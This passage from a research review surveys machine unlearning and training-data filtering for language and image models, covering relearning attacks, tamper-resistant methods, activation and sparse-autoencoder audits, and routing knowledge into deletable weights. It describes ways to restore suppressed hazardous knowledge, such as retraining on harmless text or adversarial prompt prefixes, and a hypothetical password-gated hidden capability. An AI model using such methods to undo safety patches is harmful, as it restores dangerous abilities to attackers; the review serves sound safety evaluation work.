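RMU's resistance here seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which training on ten harmless examples almost completely undid the unlearning. The choice of examples may explain the difference. If a retain set includes ordinary biology, that material is similar enough to dangerous biology to trigger some of RMU's scrambling, so training on it could teach the model to stop scrambling. Mathematics problems probably wouldn't trigger the scrambling, so training on them would leave it in place.

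The third study, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), retrained models on TOFU's forget set after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or training to reply "I don't know". Models from all three methods quickly recovered the forgotten answers. None of the three studies measures how many retraining steps it takes to undo each method. Together they give no reason to think that degraded output is generally more permanent than refusal.

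Training a model to imitate a weaker one doesn't reliably remove knowledge either, as Lee and colleagues' relearning test showed.

### Methods built to resist retraining

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning survive retraining. Some methods simulate an attacker's retraining during unlearning. Others look for model weights that can change a little without the ability returning. The earliest attempts were fragile. Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material, by trying more learning rates and training for longer. They recovered as much ability as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Roger wrote that TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, failed when the attacker used LoRA.

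By 2025 the evidence was mixed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) concluded that even defences built to resist tampering "can be easily undone". Fan and colleagues found that most such defences made patches last longer when models were retrained on the forget set or on unrelated tasks. The two findings are compatible because Fan and colleagues attacked every model with the same learning rate, whereas a determined attacker would try several and keep the best. One of the protected methods had also used the mathematics problems while applying its patch, so they were not a fully independent test of that method.

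TAR, one of the methods more resistant to retraining in this comparison, damaged written answers on unrelated tasks much more than plain RMU did. Another addition to RMU, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, did not consistently make the unlearning more resistant to retraining.

Papers from 2026 report further progress, but none shows that an unlearned model is as slow to relearn as one that never had the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows Deeb and Roger's design, retraining models on some facts and testing them on others. After retraining, models unlearned with its method, MCU, had markedly lower accuracy on dangerous cybersecurity questions, and the method preserved other abilities. This is relatively good evidence because the model learned the tested facts in its original training, and the retraining shouldn't teach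 it the answers.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* includes a control that many other studies lack, a model trained without the forget set. Models unlearned with the paper's method, DareU, relearned the forget set more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, but faster than the control learned it. So DareU leaves some trace of the forget set, though less than the other methods do. The test used TOFU, which may make all the methods look more effective than they are.

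A very low score before retraining still doesn't predict whether the forgetting will last. *BLADE* (August 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade a small model's answers about one set of forgotten TOFU authors, with lower grades for better forgetting. The paper's method scored 0.010, and seven other methods scored between 0.615 and 1.825. After the researchers trained the model on the forget set for one pass, the forgetting weakened. The forget set contains the answers, so some of that decline would happen in any model.

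A control is also useful when retraining uses no real examples of the forgotten material. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, restored forgotten categories in image classifiers using only artificial data generated from the edited model. For some unlearning methods, recovery was greater than in a matched control model that had never seen the category, which is stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than recovery alone.

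The more an unlearning method is designed to obstruct retraining, the less a tester can learn from a failed attempt about what remains in the weights. Roger imagines a patch that hides dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, in a model that is also very hard to fine-tune. Retraining would not bring the knowledge back, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

### Protection for models that stay on a server

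A patch can be useful without removing knowledge, because someone who can only send prompts to a company's server can't retrain the model. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. They recommend testing for removal mainly because researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts. Fan and colleagues found that patches that withstood retraining on the forget set also tended to withstand adversarial prompts, so retraining tests may help developers judge a model's resistance to prompts even when outsiders can't retrain it.

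Prompts can still recover a good deal of accuracy. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, researchers searched for text to put in front of dangerous questions and raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%, the NPO model's to 46.0%, and the refusing DPO model's to 49.0%. To find this text, they needed the models' weights, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. Even with the right prompt, the RMU model's written answers were often confidently wrong, so an attacker would have gained less than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

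The protection is weaker if the company lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, as many do. The company can reject training data about weapons, but it would struggle to reject harmless articles like those Hu and colleagues used without also turning away medical customers. A customer could also undo a patch by accident. Someone who fine-tuned the NPO version of Qwen on mathematics problems would have no reason to suspect that the model could now answer more questions about dangerous biology correctly.

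A company can reduce this risk by choosing a patch that withstands ordinary fine-tuning, testing each customer's version for dangerous knowledge before it is used, and keeping filters outside the model. Hu and colleagues note that a prompt filter would be a simple defence against their attack.

A developer can't use any of these measures after publishing the weights. Undoing a patch with 1,000 examples instead of ten takes an attacker very little extra effort, and once one person has shared a restored copy, anyone else can download it.

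## Looking inside networks after unlearning

Testers can also look for hidden knowledge in a model's activations. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't teach the model the answers. One common tool is a probe, a small separate predictor that uses the activations to guess, for example, whether a picture contains a bird. A probe can find information that the network itself never uses. Another tool is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another and records how the output changes. Patching shows what the rest of the network does with the information, but the copied activations may add information that the tested model lacked.

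### Splitting activations into features

Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent many more concepts than it has activations at any one layer. Each concept therefore involves many activations, and each activation contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder, the extra network that Shi and colleagues used on image generators, is meant to separate the concepts. It turns the activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list.

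Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such networks on a language model that has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. In simplified form, an autoencoder of this kind computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_{32}\big(\max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}h + b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ turn it into 65,536 candidate features, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction for each feature, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of the directions for the 32 features kept. Training brings $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because the autoencoder can use only about 0.05% of its features at a time, it tends to learn features that each respond to something specific, such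 as a subject or a visual pattern, but researchers have to check what each one responds to.

### Bringing back birds and petrol pumps

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders to test 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They started with a network that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures. They fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes, using two different datasets, and then made it unlearn one class from each: birds from the first and petrol pumps from the second. The test went as follows for birds:

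1. Find the 20 features that best distinguish birds from the other classes.
2. Show the same picture of a bird to the original model and the unlearned one, and record these features at one layer of each.
3. Change the unlearned model's values using the original's.
4. Turn the features back into activations, run the unlearned model's remaining layers, and see whether it now answers "bird".

Setting the chosen features to zero lowered the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class by 83 to 99 percentage points, depending on the dataset and layer, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

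For each chosen feature, the third step computes

$$\hat h = h_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{unlearned}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original model's value, but Jang and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0.5 in the unlearned one, the new value is $0.5 + 10 \times 1.5 = 15.5$, almost eight times the original value.

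They repeated the test at three layers. The table gives the highest accuracy on the forgotten class that restoration reached at any of them.

| Method | What it does | Birds | Petrol pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Fine-tunes the pretrained network again without the class | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Finetune | Trains further on the other classes | 94.0% | 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | Adds gradient ascent on the class | 100% | 82.0% |
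| RandomLabel | Trains on random labels for the class | 100% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original's answers on the class | 100% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights most relevant to the class | 96.3% | 100% |
| L1-Sparse | Trains further while pushing weights towards zero | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| UNSIR | Trains on damaging noise, then repairs the rest | 86.7% | 82.3% |
| SSD | Shrinks the weights most important to the class | 48.3% | 38.6% |
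| CF-K | Trains only the last layers further | 27.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent model on the class | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | Resets the last layers and trains them again | 0% | 0% |

Before restoration, the network unlearned with Finetune still recognised 46.9% of the birds, and no other method left accuracy above 12.2% on either class. Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class, and that EU-K, which resets whole layers, deletes it.

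The result for Retrain makes the first conclusion hard to accept as it stands. Retrain was fine-tuned without the bird class, yet restoration brought it to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features useful for recognising birds that survive from pretraining, which is plausible because ImageNet-21K includes birds. A similar score for RandomLabel therefore doesn't show that it left behind anything that retraining would have removed. A proper never-trained control would also need to be pretrained without birds.

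The restored values also come from the original model, like the steering vectors in Shi and colleagues' test. *TULIP* (2026) reports that a language model's later layers can read a fact out of activations that carry it just as well when the model never learned the fact as when it did. Restoring the answer "bird" may therefore show only that the later layers still work.

EU-K's score of zero is ambiguous for a related reason. The method leaves the earliest layers unchanged, so they may still represent birds well, even if the new last layers can't turn that representation into the right label. Restoration lowered accuracy for some models. Bad-T, for example, recognised 9.5% of birds before restoration and at most 0.6% after. Deletion alone would have left the score unchanged, so the tenfold push probably disrupted these networks. EU-K, Bad-T and CF-K came closest to deletion on this test, but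 it can't distinguish a missing representation from a broken connection to the output.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) scores unlearning in language models by comparing the original model, the unlearned model and a model trained without the forget set. It measures the probability of each token in the name or fact to be forgotten and ignores the stock phrases around it, which any model could predict. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means no more of it can be recovered than from the model trained without the forget set.

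### Two features on one axis

Nobody knows in advance how a large network represents a given concept. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) therefore built networks small enough to follow every step. Each network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 16 from them. The features must share those four numbers, so the directions that represent them overlap. In the extreme case, two features, A and B, lie on the same axis with opposite signs.

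A version with a single number shows the consequences. Let $h = A - B$, and let the network read the features back with

$$\text{A output} = \max(0,\, h), \qquad \text{B output} = \max(0,\, -h + b)$$

where $b$ is a constant called a bias, which starts at 0. If only A is present, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only B is present, at 0.6, then $h = -0.6$ and they are 0 and 0.6. One number is enough for both as long as they rarely occur together.

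Suppose a developer wants the network to stop outputting B. A linear edit that erases B's direction sets $h$ to 0 for every input, so the network loses A as well. Changing $b$ to $-1$ also stops B's output, because $-h - 1$ can't rise above 0 when B is at most 1. A's output stays correct, but $h$ still contains the information about B. For example, it is still $-0.6$ when B is 0.6. Setting $b$ back to 0 restores B's output.

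| Input | $h$ | A output | B output, $b = 0$ | B output, $b = -1$ | $\lvert -h - 1 \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Only B, at 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The last column shows a false recovery. Replacing the cut-off at zero with the absolute value raises B's output from 0 to 0.4 when B is present, but raises it even more when B is absent. A test of recovery therefore has to include inputs without the forgotten feature. Jang and colleagues' main results cover only pictures of the forgotten class, so they don't show whether the same intervention would make the classifier label other pictures as birds.

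If the two directions are not exactly opposite, a linear edit can erase B and keep A, at a price. It has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. The factor is about 2.3 at $\rho = -0.9$ and 7.1 at $\rho = -0.99$, and it grows without limit as the directions approach exact opposites. In 30 of the trained networks with exactly opposite features, erasing B's direction more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the read-out to suppress B left the error on A unchanged.

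In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues trained 1,500 networks, 100 at each of 15 angles, to suppress B while freezing the part that compresses the inputs. They then restored B's old bias from a saved copy and changed nothing else. They measured detection as the probability that B's output is higher for a random input with B than for one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For networks with opposite features, detection was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 after the bias was restored. Similar networks had scored about 0.85 before suppression. The absolute value scored 0.159, far worse than guessing.

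Recovery was partial: the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms. Some of the loss is unavoidable when features share an axis, because A at 0.3 alone and A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 both give $h = 0.3$. But average detection after restoration was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all 15 angles, so a read-out can hide a feature whether or not it shares a direction with another. Sharing matters mainly because erasing a shared direction also damages the other feature.

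Freezing the first part of the network guaranteed that B's representation would survive. When Samanta and colleagues let that part train too, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023 in networks with opposite features, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Unexpectedly, most of the shrinkage came from training the other 15 outputs, which reduced B's contribution almost as far even with no penalty on B. B occurred independently of the other features, so it acted as noise in their reconstruction, which training removed. When the researchers kept B out of the inputs, its contribution didn't shrink at all.

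This effect might be weaker for dangerous knowledge in a language model. Virology is related to much of the medicine that a developer wants the model to keep, so training on that medicine could preserve part of the virology. Even in the small networks, a flexible probe still detected B with a score of 0.72, down from 0.93, though adding a little noise lowered the score to chance.

### Suppression inside language models

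Studies of language models also find added suppression, though with less exact methods. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide*, estimated how much each activation in Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, contributed to a correct answer:

$$\text{influence}_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation and $P$ is the probability of the answer. An activation of 2 that raises $P$ by 0.1 per unit has an influence of 0.2. Removing the knowledge should shrink such positive influences. A patch could instead leave the 0.2 in place and create an influence of −0.2 elsewhere to cancel it. Yang and colleagues found mostly this second pattern in five common methods, which included refusal training as well as RMU, the method that produces gibberish. The formula only estimates the effect of small changes, so it can't prove that the original knowledge still works,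 but the models' recovery after fine-tuning supports that reading.

Hong (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion by examining model weights. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors in which a model stored its knowledge of particular concepts. Removing these vectors directly did remove the knowledge.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined features that indicate whether the model recognizes a name. Methods based on gradient ascent weakened the features for familiar names but did not strengthen those for unfamiliar names, so the model still represented a forgotten person differently from someone it had never encountered.

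A signal of this kind is much less than a usable skill. The classifiers needed only enough information to choose one of ten labels, and Samanta and colleagues' networks had to output only a single number. Helping someone with a cyberattack requires many facts and steps in the right order, and a probe that recognises the subject doesn't show that the model can still put them together. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that, among models of up to 7 billion parameters, those with more residual knowledge in their activations were also easier to attack successfully. This is some evidence that the signal is a useful warning, though it doesn't measure how much skill an attacker would get.

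Features that respond to a subject may also be the wrong ones to change. Seo and Kim trained their model to suppress 64 features at each of three layers, chosen because they responded most to text about cybersecurity. The model's score on dangerous cybersecurity questions fell from 43.0% to 26.8%. But suppressing the same number of random directions lowered it to 32.4%, so about two thirds of the fall didn't depend on choosing those features. On a sample of 100 cybersecurity prompts, both edited models gave empty answers at least 90% of the time, which means much of the apparent forgetting was a general failure to produce text.

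*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes judging unlearning by the risk in a model's outputs instead of by comparison with a model never trained on the unwanted data, since even a model trained on clean data can misbehave. This standard is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's server, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

### The footprint of a patch

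Unlearning can reveal what a developer wanted a model to forget, even if the model never gives the forgotten answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed this using only unlearned models' output. In one set of tests, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, which is a perfect score on the usual check. The researchers still worked out 96% of the forgotten questions from the pattern of unexpected refusals. About four in ten of the questions they flagged were false alarms, and they relied on having similar questions that the model had not forgotten.

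A refusal can reveal sensitive information. If a medical assistant answers freely about a patient but refuses to discuss any link with HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that there is a link. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same general point, that an attacker who can't retrieve any knowledge may still infer what the developer targeted.

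Gibberish on the forgotten subject is at least as conspicuous, and unlearning also leaves traces on unrelated subjects. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that could tell unlearned models from the originals more than 90% of the time, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material. Larger models were easier to detect. The traces were clearest in the activations, and sometimes appeared only in earlier layers, so people who see only a chatbot's text have less evidence of unlearning.

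A fluent wrong answer attracts less attention, at least the first time. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to the method that had made a model produce generic fiction in place of Harry Potter. The newer method trains a model on false passages about real people, such as the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave Varchi's birthplace as New York City. A reader who knew only that Varchi lived during the Renaissance might notice that the city didn't exist yet, but many of the false answers contain no such clue.

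When asked to confirm statements about the forgotten people, the edited model agreed with every one, true or false. The original model also accepted about 48% of the false statements that were unrelated to the training passages, but if its mistakes were independent, it would accept five such statements in a row only about 2.5% of the time. The edited model did not agree with every statement about other people, so its answers indicated which names someone had wanted to hide. It said yes more often when the training had hidden the answers more thoroughly.

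On multiple-choice questions with five options, the edited model gave the falsehood from its training an average probability of 0.29, compared with 0.03 in the original model. It still picked the right answer 36.7% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Sun and colleagues' method, which trains the model to give every option equal probability, reduced this to 18.9%. That model answered 93% of open questions by saying it had no information, which hides the answer better but may make the unlearning target easier to identify.

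How much a refusal reveals depends on what a model without the knowledge would normally say. It would be unusual for a model to have no information about a president, but not about a minor historian. Consistent with this, Au and colleagues' search recovered 78% of the forgotten questions on average from models trained to respond as they do to unfamiliar subjects, and at least 94% from models trained with the two other methods.

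No study here uses the same search to compare refusals, gibberish and fluent falsehoods. Au and colleagues looked for refusals, so their method would probably miss a model that states falsehoods fluently, though a few yes-or-no questions might catch it. Answers that are just worse than the model could give, like those Fable 5 was meant to give about AI development, contain no planted falsehood to look for.

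## Models trained without the material in the first place

A developer can try to keep a model from learning an unwanted ability by removing the relevant material from its pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during it.

A model trained this way answers questions on the missing subject, but badly, unless its developer also trains it to refuse them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training text of several small language models. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria" many times. Another fluently suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user could mistake such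 answers for those of a model that has undergone unlearning, but here no later change to the model is suppressing better ones.

A model trained without the material is, in principle, the control against which researchers judge unlearning. But the developer's filter may miss some of the material, and someone who downloads the model can still teach it the subject.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training text

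O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to the dangerous biology that WMDP covers. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data, as about 92% do.
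2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it scores as dangerous.

The whole process added less than 1% to the computation used in training. In one test, the word list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues still used the list alone for most of their training, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

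They also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they used two stricter versions. The first drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. The table gives the results, along with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

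| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering lowered the model's score to about the level of guessing when it couldn't compare the answer options. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from general tricks for multiple-choice tests, and some from biology that the filter missed or that the model inferred from permitted text.

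Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, lowered the multiple-choice score further than filtering the training data did. But its effect wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking had therefore left more of the knowledge in the model than filtering had, despite the lower score.

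The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached about 50% on the standard biology test, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a much stronger model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced their model's margin over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, while the model kept its useful ones.

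### What the filtered models could still learn

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance is much stronger evidence of removal than a low initial score.

This result is less reassuring for a developer who wants to publish the weights. The retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, but they don't know how much an attacker would need.

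Supplying the missing facts in the prompt is even easier. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions meant to be easy for a non-expert who has read the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. They lacked the facts but could still read and use them. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

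A company that keeps its model on a server could use this weakness to its advantage by training one model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a database of that material only for vetted users.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They speculate, plausibly, that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge.

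The researchers also hoped that teaching false biology would strengthen the filter. It gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

### Removing words instead of documents

An article about indoor farming may mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep that sentence or remove the entire article. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder.

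The placeholder version of the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as badly as an ordinary model had early in its training, after using about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, but not of subjects further from medicine.

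Retraining also reversed document filtering more easily than placeholder filtering. Rathi and Radford trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens as a model patched with RMU, the method that produces gibberish. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for filtering documents.

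A developer can also teach a filtered model to refuse openly. Rathi and Radford gave their models examples of refusals to medical questions and normal answers to other requests. On new medical questions, the placeholder version refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

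Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognise a subject it was never trained on because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, their filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore replace the bad answers with a visible refusal for the whole missing subject, but would have trouble setting different rules for different parts of it.

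### A genome model without certain viruses

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA instead of text. Its developers published the weights. For safety, they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) from the training data. As a result, the model's predictions about those viruses were poor. It still produces predictions about them when asked, so a biologist has to know about the exclusion to distrust the results.

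According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, filtering the training data is the usual safeguard for such models. Later studies concluded that filtering is not durable enough to rely on alone once anyone can download and modify the model.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and people lying on grass

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported users' complaints that it drew grotesquely distorted people. A person lying on grass became the standard example. DIOcheng wrote in *Girl lying on the grass*, posted on the model's download page, that Stability's older SDXL drew the scene very well. Another user there found the new model excellent at lettering and at objects other than people.

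Many people blamed a filter. Techzine described online speculation that Stability had removed adult content too aggressively, and pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability had trained on pictures filtered in this way. The idea is reasonable, because a filter meant to catch nudity could also discard many innocent pictures of people lying down, leaving the model with few examples of that pose.

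But the cause is not established. The Medium version was also one of the smaller models in a family that ranged from 800 million to 8 billion parameters, and one user blamed short prompts. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024), Stability later admitted that the release "didn't fully meet our standards" but didn't explain why. The company advertised version 3.5 with a picture of a woman on grass, but this improvement doesn't identify the cause either, because Stability could have changed much more than the filter. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training pictures were filtered, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text.

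If the filter was responsible, the distorted bodies were an accident, whereas people suspected Microsoft of jumbling logos on purpose. Users would have found it just as hard to tell why the pictures were bad.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues found that a developer with a finished model can train a new one on the outputs of an unlearned model instead of sorting all the original training data. They first hid the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model never receives the old weights, so it can learn only what those outputs convey.

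Starting from random weights is essential, because a model that already has the ability can keep it while imitating a control never trained on the material. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same control learned the ability about as slowly as the control did.

The main experiments used small models. One had learned English and Korean and had to unlearn Korean, and another had to unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Distillation slowed relearning after each of three unlearning methods, in some cases making it nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data.

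How much protection distillation gave depended on how well the unlearning before it had worked. In arithmetic, a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about forbidden problems left it with 1.3% accuracy on those problems and 80% on the ones it should still solve. With RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%, and distillation then gave less protection.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They call this version UNDO, and it changes every weight as follows:

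$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of each old weight is removed. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned one until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

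More damage takes more compute to repair but makes the lost ability harder to relearn. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted retraining as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model from Google. It slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues put this down to too little repair, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

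### Confining a skill to weights that can be deleted

Another approach trains the model on the forbidden subject but controls where in the network that knowledge is stored. During training, each weight has a gradient, a number that shows how to change it to reduce the model's error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set some of these gradients to zero, depending on the text. A passage on the forbidden subject then changes mainly the weights reserved for that subject, and the developer deletes those weights after training.

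The advantage of routing forbidden text, rather than leaving it out of training, comes from the text that the labels miss. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues made a model store what it learned about predicting the word "California" along a single dimension of its activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although nobody had routed them there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. An unlabelled document about viruses may likewise mostly update the reserved weights, whereas a document that a filter misses updates the whole model.

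Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. Training treated the articles in three ways:

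- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles trained the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights, then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model patched with RMU. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science raised this to 350, but did more harm to the model's knowledge of those subjects.

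The method slowed the learning of general knowledge as much as a 5% to 6% cut in computing power would have. That slight weakness may explain part of the model's resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with a biology-filtered one of equal general ability, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption directly on a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. About 144 million tokens of the Spanish were unlabeled, yet after deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

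In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every restricted subject. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Removing a subject's modules had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject, and the model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. One training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed a run each. When half the data had no labels, GRAM removed more of the restricted knowledge than filtering did.

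Removing a module can have nearly the same effect as filtering and still leave a good deal of ability. In a test on children's stories, the model without the module for stories about deadlines predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that was 61% of the way through training. For the filtered model, the figure was 65%. Children's stories share most of their language, so a model can learn much about one topic from the others. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

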